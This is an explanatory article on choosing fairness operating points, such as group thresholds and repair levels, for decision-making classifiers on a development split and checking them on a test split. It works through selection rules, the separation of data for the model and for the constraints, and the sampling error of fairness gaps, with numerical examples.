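# Choosing fairness operating points on a development split and checking them on a test split

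## What is a fairness operating point, and why is it checked on separate data?

Many models that inform decisions about people, in lending, hiring or medicine, give each person a score that estimates a probability, such as that of repaying a loan or returning to hospital. Turning the score into a decision requires a rule, usually a threshold above which the answer is yes. *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, a set of online notes, uses "operating point" for the choice of such a threshold. In fairness work, the operating point can also include several thresholds and any parameter that changes the scores before the thresholds apply. It is chosen to make the model treat groups of people more equally.

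People choose the operating point on the development split, which many papers call the validation or calibration set. They then check it on the test split, which played no part in training or in choosing the point. The improvement is often smaller on the test split.

### From scores to rates

A hypothetical lender approves every applicant who scores above 0.50. A positive case is an applicant who would repay, and we assume the lender also knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

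| | Repayers approved (TP) | Repayers refused (FN) | Defaulters approved (FP) | Defaulters refused (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,000 people) | 480 | 120 | 80 | 320 |
| Group B (500 people) | 120 | 80 | 30 | 270 |

Three rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
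| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The rates differ even though both groups face the same cut-off, because each rate depends on how much of a group's score distribution lies above it. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) expresses a group's TPR at cut-off t as one minus the area to the left of t under the density of its positives' scores, and its FPR as the same quantity for its negatives. The paper's example is a classifier that predicts whether a face in a CelebA photo is labelled "attractive". Scores for the two genders have visibly different distributions, so the default cut-off produces different error rates.

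Each of the main parity definitions requires one or two of these rates to match across groups. Ŷ = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, and A is the group.

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The lender's gap is the difference in selection rates, 0.26.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The gap is the difference in TPR, 0.20.
- Equalized odds: the TPRs match and so do the FPRs. The gap is the larger of the two differences, max(0.20, 0.10) = 0.20.

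A "fairness gap" is any of these differences, and a gap of zero means parity. With more than two groups, Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, take the largest difference between any two of them. For a regressor, demographic parity means the whole distribution of predictions is the same in each group, so the gap is a distance between distributions.

The formula should be stated every time, because different formulas can give quite different numbers for the same counts. Jang and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared TPR and FPR differences, which is 0.05 for the lender. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses the ratio of selection rates, which is 0.30/0.56 = 0.54 here, well below the 0.8 in the "80 percent rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates.

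No single setting can satisfy every fairness criterion. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when the groups differ in their share of positives (60% and 40% for the lender) and the score carries any information about a yes-or-no outcome. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) lists another criterion, sufficiency, which requires that people who receive the same decision have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group. So somebody has to decide which gap matters and set a fairness limit, the largest gap they will accept.

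### Group thresholds

The most direct way to shrink a gap is to give each group its own cut-off, called a group threshold. Suppose the lender lowers group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.42, which approves 36 more repayers and 45 more defaulters. Group B's TPR rises to 156/200 = 0.78, and the equal opportunity gap drops to 0.02. Its FPR rises to 0.25, so the equalized odds gap is 0.05. The selection-rate gap is still about 0.10. The operating point is now the pair of thresholds (0.50, 0.42).

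*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to find the best such point. Its post-processing method leaves the trained model unchanged and uses only the score, the group and the outcome. The method starts with each group's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. Equal opportunity requires a point with the same TPR on each curve. If the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group can always achieve this, and a search over the shared TPR finds the pair of thresholds with the lowest expected loss.

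Equalized odds is harder, because all groups must be at the same point on the plot and their curves might not meet at a useful one. Hardt and colleagues therefore randomize between two thresholds. Anyone below the lower threshold is rejected, anyone above the upper one is accepted, and a biased coin flip decides the cases in between. This can reach any point on the line between the two thresholds' points on the curve, and suitable pairs of thresholds cover the whole area between the curve and the diagonal. The points that all groups can reach are those under every group's curve.

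The lender could aim for an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.72. Group B reaches these rates if the lender applies the 0.50 cut-off to a random third of the group's applicants and 0.42 to the rest. Group A already has the right FPR, but its TPR is 0.08 too high, and the lender can lower it only by discarding information. It can do this by ignoring the score for a random 13.3% of group A and approving each of those applicants with probability 0.20. As a result, 48 fewer repayers in group A are approved, with no benefit to anyone in group B.

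The open-source toolkit Fairlearn implements equalized odds this way. In its user guide's example of predicting hospital readmission, the fitted rule for patients recorded as Asian ignores the score 44.5% of the time and instead predicts readmission with probability 0.511. According to the guide, philosophers call this kind of adjustment "leveling down", the method needs each person's group at the moment of decision, and separate thresholds might count as disparate treatment under US law. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 0.05 removes the need to randomize. The lender wouldn't need to randomize at that tolerance either, because its fixed pair (0.50, 0.42) already has an equalized odds gap of 0.05.

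Fairlearn also randomizes between thresholds for equal opportunity, although Hardt and colleagues don't need to. Its printed rule for women uses a threshold of 0.110 with probability 0.628 and 0.096 with probability 0.371; for men, it uses 0.104 nearly always. Fairlearn randomizes because a finite sample gives a stepped curve instead of a smooth one, and an exact match between the groups usually falls between two steps. The match is therefore exact only on that sample.

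The profit a lender gives up for parity depends on how parity is defined. Hardt and colleagues compared several definitions on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 18% of borrowers default on some account. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. With the single threshold, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than others. Demographic parity reversed that gap, which is a reason to record a gap's sign as well as its size.

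### Transformation parameters

The other kind of setting changes the numbers themselves and can keep the same threshold for every group. Feldman and colleagues change the input features with a quantile map. They find a person's rank within their group, then replace the person's value with the value at that rank in a common "median" distribution. In their made-up example, women's SAT scores have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50, and the common distribution has mean 475 and standard deviation 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both scores become 625.

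A full map can cost accuracy, so Feldman and colleagues add a repair level λ between 0 and 1. In the version they call geometric repair,

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value.

At λ = 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5, which halves the gap between them. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) applies the same formula to a model's scores and proves that its measure of unequal positive rates falls to (1 − λ) times the starting value.

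That proportion holds for some gaps but not others. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) criticises geometric repair because λ may have no effect on the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the groups apart from the values. One of its examples has two uniform distributions that are far apart. If they span 10 to 11 and −11 to −10, its formulas give no overlap until λ passes about 0.95, so until then the repaired value still reveals the group. The paper also describes another form of partial repair, in which a bound on that distance shrinks in proportion to 1 − λ. A repair level of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning for fairness, and whoever picks it has to measure the gap they care about.

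### Three splits, and why the point has to be frozen

All the rates above are estimated from samples, so they are subject to sampling error. Hardt and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside. With two groups and two outcomes, their method needs only eight numbers, and they reason that samples give very accurate estimates of them when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. That seems fair for 301,536 credit scores but doubtful for the firefighter promotion data that Feldman and colleagues use, where a one-third test split of 118 exam takers leaves about 39 people across both groups.

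The standard precaution is to divide the data into three splits: a training split for fitting the model, a development split for choosing the operating point, and a test split for checking it. Cruz and Hardt do this with US census data. They fit 1,000 models per data set on 60% of the rows. They use another 20% to choose a model and solve for its group thresholds at each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01. They then measure accuracy and gap on the withheld 20%.

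Choosing the operating point on the training split saves data but can fail badly, because a flexible model may fit its training labels perfectly. Every group then has a TPR of 1, so the gap is already zero and there is nothing to correct. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem for three tree-based models with a fairness method applied at training time. Their equal opportunity gaps were all 0% on the training data, but 8.8%, 7.5% and 11.8% on the test data. Setting group thresholds on held-out data instead gave test gaps of 1.1%, 3.3% and 2.9%. This comparison changes the method as well as the data, so the held-out split may not account for all of the improvement, but the zero gaps on the training data were clearly not evidence of fairness on new data.

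A separate development split solves that problem but leaves a subtler one, because the operating point was chosen for doing best on that split. Suppose two settings have the same true gap, and each one's estimate is independently as likely to fall below the truth as above it. The smaller of the two estimates then falls below the truth three times out of four. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech use a similar argument to show that a validation estimate is biased towards optimism. They add that once an estimate influences which model someone picks, the data behind it have become validation data, whatever their label. Anyone who adjusts a threshold after seeing the test gap and then checks the gap again is therefore using the test split as a second development split. Course notes at UMass Amherst recommend keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

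The whole setting has to be frozen before the test split is used. For group thresholds, that means the cut-offs and any mixing probabilities. For a quantile map, it means both λ and the map itself, including the estimated group distributions. If someone re-estimates the ranks on the test data and applies full repair, the groups will match there almost by construction, and they will learn nothing about how the map treats new people.

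The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*). Validation data are used to tune a system's "non-learnable parameters", which seem to include a threshold, and testing data are used for an "independent evaluation". The Act allows the validation set to be part of the training set, but the zeros in *OxonFair* are a reason not to do this.

### The retained share

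A simple ratio expresses how much of the improvement carries over:

retained share = (test gap before − test gap after) / (development gap before − development gap after).

Suppose the lender's equal opportunity gap falls from 0.20 to 0.02 on the development split, as above, and from 0.19 to 0.07 on the test split. The gains are 0.18 and 0.12, so the retained share is 0.12/0.18, or 67%. Each gain is measured from the baseline on its own split. Subtracting the test result of 0.07 from the development baseline of 0.20 would give a gain of 0.13 and overstate the retained share as 72%.

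The ratio doesn't show whether the point meets its fairness limit. With a limit of 0.05, the lender's setting passes on the development split, where the gap is 0.02, and fails on the test split, where it is 0.07, even though two thirds of the gain carried over. A model that started with a gap of 0.06 could keep far less of its gain and still pass.

The retained share also becomes unstable when the development gain is small. If the true gain equals the development gain and sampling noise moves the test gain by up to 0.02 in either direction, a development gain of 0.18 gives a retained share between 89% and 111%. With a development gain of 0.02, the share can be anywhere from 0% to 200%, and with a gain of zero it is undefined. For small gains, the four gaps themselves are more informative.

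## How is the operating point chosen on the development split?

The operating point is chosen from a list of candidates, each with an accuracy and a fairness gap measured on the development split. Suppose the lender has three candidates and limits the fairness gap to 0.05.

| Setting | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Z | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The three form a Pareto frontier, meaning that none is both more accurate and fairer than another. The lender needs a rule for choosing among them, and the common rules lead to different choices.

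### The most accurate setting within the limit

The simplest rule is to discard every candidate whose gap exceeds the limit and choose the most accurate of the rest. At a limit of 0.05 the lender chooses Z, and at 0.10 it chooses Y. The lender also needs a rule for ties. Among equally accurate settings, Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, choose the one with the smallest gap and, if a tie remains, the one with the lowest thresholds.

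MathWorks' MATLAB function *fairnessThresholder* automates this kind of search on validation data. Its default limits are ±0.05 for differences in selection rate or TPR, and 0.8 to 1.25 for the ratio of selection rates. The threshold defines a zone of uncertain cases in which members of the reference group get the negative label and everyone else gets the positive one. In the documentation's example, which predicts income from US census data, women's selection rate is 0.74 times men's on the test data before any adjustment. The chosen threshold gives a ratio of 0.97 on the validation data. Because the two ratios come from different splits, their difference doesn't measure the improvement. The function returns an empty threshold if no candidate meets the limits or if the original model already met them, so the user has to check which case applies.

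The rule can also be reversed by setting a minimum accuracy and choosing the point with the smallest gap among those that meet it. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) did this in *Balancing out Bias* for a classifier that predicts people's professions from their online biographies. The best existing method had a development accuracy of 75.7%, so they set the minimum two percentage points lower, at 73.7%.

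Which method looks better can depend on whether the minimum is set on accuracy or on fairness. In *fairlib*, an open-source toolkit, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) compare two debiasing methods, FairSCL and INLP, on the same kind of biographies. When accuracy must be at least 0.70, INLP reaches a fairness score (one minus the gap) of about 0.95 and FairSCL about 0.89. When fairness must be at least 0.96, FairSCL has the higher accuracy, about 0.53 against 0.49 for INLP.

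### Distance to the optimum

A hard limit passes a gap of 0.049 and fails one of 0.051, whatever the accuracies. Distance to the optimum, or DTO, looks for a compromise instead. Han and colleagues turn each gap into a fairness score, divide accuracy and fairness by the best value that any candidate achieves, and measure the straight-line distance to the point (1, 1):

DTO = √[(1 − accuracy / best accuracy)² + (1 − fairness / best fairness)²].

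The point (1, 1) represents a hypothetical model with both the best accuracy and the best fairness. The operating point is the candidate with the lowest DTO. For the lender, the best accuracy is 0.82 and the best fairness is 0.96.

| Setting | Relative accuracy | Relative fairness | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.82/0.82 = 1.000 | 0.84/0.96 = 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Y | 0.80/0.82 = 0.976 | 0.93/0.96 = 0.969 | 0.040 |
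| Z | 0.74/0.82 = 0.902 | 0.96/0.96 = 1.000 | 0.098 |

DTO picks Y, whose gap of 0.07 breaks the limit. The first rule picked Z from the same three candidates. Anyone with a real fairness limit therefore can't rely on DTO alone, though they could apply the limit first and then use DTO to choose among the candidates that pass.

The candidate with the lowest DTO is always on the Pareto frontier, but a candidate's DTO depends on the other candidates in the comparison. In *Balancing out Bias*, an undebiased classifier with 82.3% accuracy and a 16.0% gap has a DTO of 0.093 in one comparison and 0.110 in another, because the second includes a model with a smaller gap.

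The ranking also depends on the ideal point. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) show in *Fair Enough* that moving it towards perfect accuracy favours the more accurate candidates. If the lender skips the division and measures the distance to an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0, X scores 0.241, Y 0.212 and Z 0.263. Y is still the closest, but X now ranks ahead of Z. *Fair Enough* acknowledges that the formula also assumes the user cares equally about accuracy and fairness.

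### A threshold at a target false positive rate

In biometric verification, a system compares two samples, such as two photos of a face, and accepts them as the same person if their similarity score is above a threshold. A false positive lets an impostor in, so operators often fix the false positive rate first and let it determine the true positive rate. The threshold is then a quantile of the scores for pairs that show different people. With 10,000 such pairs in the development split and a target rate of 0.1%, the threshold lies between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores, so that ten pairs pass.

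This rule doesn't take the fairness gap into account. Suppose each of two groups supplies 5,000 of those pairs, and eight of the ten false matches come from one group. The overall rate is on target, but the groups' rates are 0.16% and 0.04%. The operator could close the gap on the development split by setting a threshold for each group at its own 0.1% quantile, but each threshold would then depend on only five pairs.

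### A weighted sum of goals

Another option is to minimise a weighted sum of the goals, such as error + w × gap. The weight w is how much extra error someone would accept to shrink the gap by one unit. For the lender, X has the lowest total when w is below about 0.22, Y when w is between about 0.22 and 2, and Z when w is above 2. Depending on w, this method can therefore give the same point as one of the earlier rules or a point that neither of them gives.

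A weighted sum can also miss reasonable settings. If Y's accuracy were 0.75 instead of 0.80, it would still be more accurate than Z and fairer than X, but no value of w would select it, while a rule with a limit of 0.10 would. This happens whenever a candidate on the frontier lies below the straight line between its neighbours on a plot of accuracy against fairness, however many weights are tried.

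### How far apart the rules can be

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues applied seven selection rules to the candidates from each of four debiasing methods, again for predicting professions from biographies. They chose candidates on a development split with 10% of the data and recorded the results on a test split with 25%. These are five of the seven results for A-ADV, which trains the classifier against a second network that tries to detect the person's group.

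| Rule used on the development split | Test accuracy | Test fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 81.3% | 58.6% |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 74.9% | 65.4% |
| Highest accuracy, gaining at least 5 points of fairness | 70.4% | 73.9% |
| Lowest DTO | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| Highest fairness | 37.9% | 99.0% |

Each of the four methods had the best test DTO under at least one of the seven rules. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could make any of the methods rank first, which is a good reason to write the rule down beforehand. Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under the whole trade-off curve, which avoids picking a point. That helps with choosing a method, but anyone deploying one still needs an operating point.

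The last row shows what can go wrong when a rule ignores accuracy. For INLP, the same rule chose a setting with perfect test fairness but an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so the model was probably labelling everyone a professor, which treats all groups alike but is useless for classification.

### A looser limit can reverse a decision and then reverse it back

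As the limit loosens, a person's predicted chance of a positive decision should only rise or only fall, so that their outcome changes at most once between the strictest limit and no limit. Nachum and Jiang call this property slack-consistency, and they found that standard methods often violate it.

Their simplest counterexample has two groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and uses demographic parity. In group 1, 60% of people who score below 0.5 are positive, nobody between 0.5 and 0.75 is, and everyone above 0.75 is. In group 2, everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is positive and nobody else is. Working out the most accurate pair of thresholds at three limits gives the following.

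| Fairness limit | Group 1 threshold | Group 2 threshold | Error rate | Group 1 member who scores 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 37.5% | Refused |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 35.5% | Approved |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 27.5% | Refused |

When the limit is loosened slightly, the best improvement it allows is to lower group 1's threshold. A threshold of 0.75 would be much better for group 1, but it is too far from group 2's to be allowed at first. Once the limit is loose enough to allow it, the optimum jumps to 0.75.

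Nachum and Jiang prove that this can't happen under demographic parity or equal opportunity if each score equals the true probability of a positive outcome given the person's features and group, and if the thresholds can be randomized. Each group's error is then a bowl-shaped function of its selection rate or TPR, with no lower minimum elsewhere. Real scores rarely equal the true probabilities, and without randomized thresholds the problem can appear even when they do. Nachum and Jiang also set group thresholds on logistic regression scores from three standard datasets: Adult (census incomes), COMPAS (reoffending) and Communities and Crime. In most cases the thresholds moved back and forth as the limit loosened.

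Tightening the limit slightly on a development split, perhaps as a safety margin, can move the thresholds a long way, so it seems worth checking the thresholds for a few nearby limits before freezing the limit.

### Why training scores mislead

All of these rules depend on how the scores are distributed, and an overfitted model's scores are distributed differently on its training data than on new people. Even if the model hasn't fitted its training labels perfectly, it pushes the scores of training positives towards 1 and training negatives towards 0. The scores of new positives and negatives overlap much more. For example, a threshold of 0.20 could have a false positive rate of 5% on the training data but 25% on new people, because more of the new negatives score above it. The shift can also differ between groups, which changes the gap between them.

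In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a deliberately oversized neural network for COMPAS without any fairness constraint. Its error rate was 21.6% on the training data and 35.3% on the test data. It exceeded the equal opportunity limit by 0.004 on the training data and by 0.046 on the test data. Narla directly compared thresholds from training data with thresholds from held-out data, and the results appear below with the other evidence on group thresholds.

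### One dataset for the model, another for the constraints

One remedy is to leave the trained model unchanged and fit a small correction on held-out data. Woodworth and colleagues did this for equalized odds in 2017. The correction has few parameters, which limits overfitting. Cotter and colleagues extend the idea to any constraint that can be written as an average over the data, and apply it during training. Their algorithm is a two-player game in which one player chooses the model's parameters using the training data and the other enforces the constraints using separate validation data.

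1. Start with equal weights on the model's loss and on each constraint.
2. Fit the model to the training data, minimising the weighted total.
3. Measure the constraints on the validation data and shift weight towards those that the model violates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the model from each round.
5. Return a random mixture of these models, in which a round counts for more if the model's loss had a high weight in it.

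Step 2 can use smooth approximations of the constraints, because an optimiser can't easily work with rates that jump as people cross a threshold. Step 3 uses the real rates. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues replaced step 5 with a search for the best mixture. This mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints.

The theory concerns the difference between a constraint's value on the validation data and its true value. For one version of the algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference stays below

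B √{[m ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)] / 2n},

where n is the number of validation records, m the number of constraints, B the range of the constraint losses, B′ a bound on the size of all the losses and ε the precision of the optimisation. The size of the model doesn't appear. If a single dataset does both jobs, the corresponding bound grows with the complexity of the model class, which for a neural network can be enormous.

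With two constraints, B = B′ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.03 for 10,000 validation records and 0.095 for 1,000. It is looser for group rates because dividing the loss by the group's share of the data increases B. It also doesn't show whether the constraints hold on the validation data. The proofs need either a near-perfect optimiser or strongly convex losses, and Cotter and colleagues ran their experiments with simpler algorithms that have no guarantee.

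They compared two approaches on four datasets, averaging over 100 random splits. The one-dataset approach used all the training records for both jobs, while the two-dataset approach gave half to each. The table shows test results for the algorithm closest to the theory. "Excess" is how far the model exceeds its worst constraint, so a negative number means it meets every constraint.

| Dataset | One dataset: error | One dataset: excess | Two datasets: error | Two datasets: excess |
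|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.173 | 0.022 | 0.199 | −0.008 |
| Business matching | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.221 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.004 |

The separation clearly helped on three of the four datasets. The exception was a private Google dataset for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. It had 19 constraints, and neither approach satisfied them all even on the data used to enforce them, so better generalization could do little to help. In a simulation that required a TPR of at least 97%, the largest networks benefited most, as the theory suggests.

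Splitting the data leaves fewer records for each job. On the three datasets where the method helped, test error rose by between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points. Some of that increase probably comes from meeting the constraints more closely rather than from training on half the data, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. The development split is also small. If the lender divides its 1,500 applicants 50/20/30 into training, development and test splits, the development split has 300 people, of whom about 40 are repayers in group B. Changing the decision for one of them changes the group's TPR by 2.5 points, which is half the fairness limit.

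Later tools use simpler forms of the same separation. OxonFair, the 2024 toolkit whose test gaps were reported earlier, fits only group thresholds on the held-out data, so changing the fairness limit doesn't require retraining the model.

### A worked protocol with a hard resource limit

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, provide a recent example of the full procedure. Their setting is one where an organisation can act on only a fixed share of cases, such as a hospital with limited beds. They use a single threshold for everyone, because they consider group thresholds unlawful in areas such as US lending and employment. Their weighted sum is

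loss = α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate + γ × TPR gap.

The researchers trained three types of model on each of three datasets (census incomes, COMPAS and a diabetes dataset), using 50% of the records. On the development split, another 20%, they searched a grid of thresholds for the lowest loss under each of 36 combinations of weights. They also found the capacity threshold, the score that only 25% of people exceed. They used the higher of the two thresholds, so the capacity limit always took priority. They applied it unchanged to the test split, the remaining 30%, and resampled that split 1,000 times (bootstrapping) to estimate the uncertainty.

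The capacity threshold decided the outcome in 80.8% of configurations, and in those cases the fairness weight γ had no effect. The 36 combinations therefore produced far fewer than 36 distinct thresholds, which matters when judging how much the search inflates the result. The gaps could stay large under the capacity limit. In the main comparison, the TPR gap was 0.254 for census incomes and 0.317 for COMPAS. Without the limit, the lowest loss on every dataset came from flagging 99% of people. The TPR gap was then 0.000, because flagging almost everyone catches nearly all the actual positives in every group.

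Freezing the threshold before the test is the practice most worth copying. The bootstrap keeps that threshold fixed, so its intervals show how precisely the test split measures performance at that threshold, but not how much the threshold would have changed with a different validation sample.

The share of people flagged on the test split should also differ a little from the 25% target, since the capacity threshold comes from other people's scores. Singh and colleagues say that it "may deviate slightly", but they report 0.250 on all three datasets. Matching the target that closely would take some luck, because sampling error alone would typically move the rate by about 1.6 percentage points with splits of 20% and 30% from a dataset of 6,136 records, the size of the COMPAS version that Cotter and colleagues used. The reported figure may be the target rather than a measured rate, so the study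 is a better guide to procedure than to how closely a frozen threshold meets its target.

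## Why can a point that passes on development data fail on test data by chance?

A frozen operating point can miss its fairness limit on the test split even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose both splits are random samples from one population, and the lender fitted a single pair of thresholds without comparing candidates. The splits still contain different people, so their fairness gaps differ. If one group is small, the gaps can easily differ by more than the limit.

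### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a frozen rule approves a share p of a group in the whole population. In a random sample of n members, each person contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent people divides it by n. The sample rate therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

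SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for the difference in selection rates between a subgroup and everyone else.

The smaller group contributes most of the variance because each group's variance is divided by its size. If both groups have a rate of 0.80 and their sizes are 100 and 900, the two terms are 0.0016 and 0.00018, so the group of 100 contributes 90% of the variance. The standard error is 0.042. Adding 900 people to the larger group would lower it only to 0.041, while adding 100 to the smaller group would lower it to 0.031.

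For demographic parity, n is the number of people in the group, but for equal opportunity it is only the number of positives. The lender's 1,500 applicants include 1,000 people in group A, of whom 600 repaid, and 500 in group B, of whom 200 repaid. At the original threshold, the same table gives a standard error of 0.026 for the selection-rate gap and 0.038 for the equal opportunity gap.

*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports this pattern for a model that predicts occupations. With samples of 10,000 and 20,000 records, the gender gap in TPR for surgeons was unstable and sometimes changed sign. The selection-rate gap was steadier, and the study recommends it for small datasets. That makes sense if the goal is demographic parity, but not for a lender that cares about equal opportunity, because the selection-rate gap doesn't measure it.

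Measuring equalized odds reliably requires enough records in each of four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, define equalized odds in terms of these cells. If any one cell has too few records, the measured gap is noisy. For example, suppose a model satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, and the test split has 100 positives and 100 negatives from one group and 900 of each from the other. The measured TPR and FPR gaps each exceed 0.05 in about 24% of test splits, and at least one of them does in about 42%.

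Measuring a TPR gap precisely can take a lot of data. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated two groups with TPRs of 95% and 90%. The smaller group made up 20% of the records, and 20% of each group were positive. A 95% chance of estimating the 0.05 gap to within 0.01 required at least 96,000 labelled records. The formula above gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower TPR. Most of the error comes from the smaller group's positives, which make up only 4% of the records.

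### Fitting error and measurement error

Suppose each split has 100 positives in one group and 900 in the other. The lender sets group thresholds that give both groups a TPR of exactly 0.80 on the development split. The TPR gap on that split is zero only because the lender chose the thresholds to make it zero.

The threshold for the smaller group is the 80th-highest score among 100 positives. Another sample of 100 would have given a different threshold. If there are no ties, the share of all positives in the population who reach the threshold follows a Beta(80, 21) distribution, whatever the distribution of scores. In general, for the k-th highest of n scores, the share follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, cites this distribution for conformal prediction, which also sets a threshold at a quantile of held-out scores.

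The true TPR therefore has a standard deviation of 0.040 for the smaller group and 0.013 for the larger group. The true gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.042, the same as the standard error above, and it exceeds 0.05 in either direction about 24% of the time. This is fitting error, which arises because the lender fitted the thresholds to a sample, so they are slightly wrong for the population.

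The test split adds measurement error. Even if the true gap were zero, the gap measured on a test split of this size would have a standard deviation of about 0.042. The development and test errors come from different people, so their variances add, and the measured test gap has a standard deviation of √(0.042² + 0.042²), or about 0.060. Its absolute value averages about 0.048 and exceeds 0.05 about 40% of the time.

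Fitting error reduces actual fairness because it changes who gets a loan, whereas measurement error changes only the fairness measured in the evaluation. With a normal approximation, the possible results have these probabilities.

| | Test gap within 0.05 | Test gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap within 0.05 | 52% | 24% |
| True gap above 0.05 | 8% | 16% |

So in about three in five failures on the test split, the true gap is within the limit, and in about one in eight passes it is above the limit. A single test result can't show whether it is one of these errors. For a test gap of 0.07, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes both zero and three times the limit.

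A larger test split reduces the false alarms but doesn't change the thresholds, so the lender would still fail 24% of the time even with an unlimited test split. Only a larger development split, with more positives from the smaller group, makes the thresholds more accurate. The size needed for a guarantee is a separate calculation, covered later.

Both errors also lower the retained share. If the equal opportunity gap was 0.20 on both splits before the adjustment, the development gain is 0.20. After the adjustment, the test gap averages 0.048, so the measured gain averages 0.152 and the retained share 76%. The true gap averages 0.034 in absolute value, which would give a retained share of 83%. So a retained share well below 100% is normal at this sample size, even when no search has caused overfitting and the population has not changed.

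### Why gap measures are biased upward

In this example the signed test gap, one group's TPR minus the other's, averages roughly zero. The absolute gap averages 0.048 because taking the absolute value turns errors in both directions into positive gaps. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common measures have this upward bias. They use Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average.

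The largest gap among many groups has the same problem, and it is usually worse. The error tends to be positive for the group with the highest measured rate and negative for the group with the lowest. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest measured TPR when every group's true TPR is 0.80, using a normal approximation.

| Number of groups | 100 positives in each | 400 positives in each |
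|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.149 | 0.075 |

With ten groups of 100 positives each, a perfectly fair model would usually exceed a limit of 0.05. The bias also distorts comparisons. Lum and colleagues point out that a model could appear less fair by language than by age just because the data contain more language groups, each with fewer people.

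Their correction applies to the variance of the rates across groups. For K groups with measured rates Yₖ and mean Ȳ, the variance is V = Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)²/(K − 1). On average, V equals the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance. The corrected estimate subtracts the second part:

corrected V = V − (1/K) Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ.

The estimator sets negative results to zero. Lum and colleagues trace it to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 0.80. The average sampling variance is 0.0032, so the uncorrected rates appear to vary with a standard deviation of nearly 0.06, even though the true rates are identical.

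With two groups, V is half the squared gap, so the correction subtracts the squared standard error from the squared gap and takes the square root. With a standard error of 0.042, a test gap of 0.07 becomes √(0.0049 − 0.0018), or about 0.056, which is still above the limit. A gap of 0.048 becomes about 0.023, and anything below 0.042 becomes zero. A corrected value of zero means that chance could account for the whole gap, but the groups' rates may still differ. The correction rightly leaves the fitting error in the estimate.

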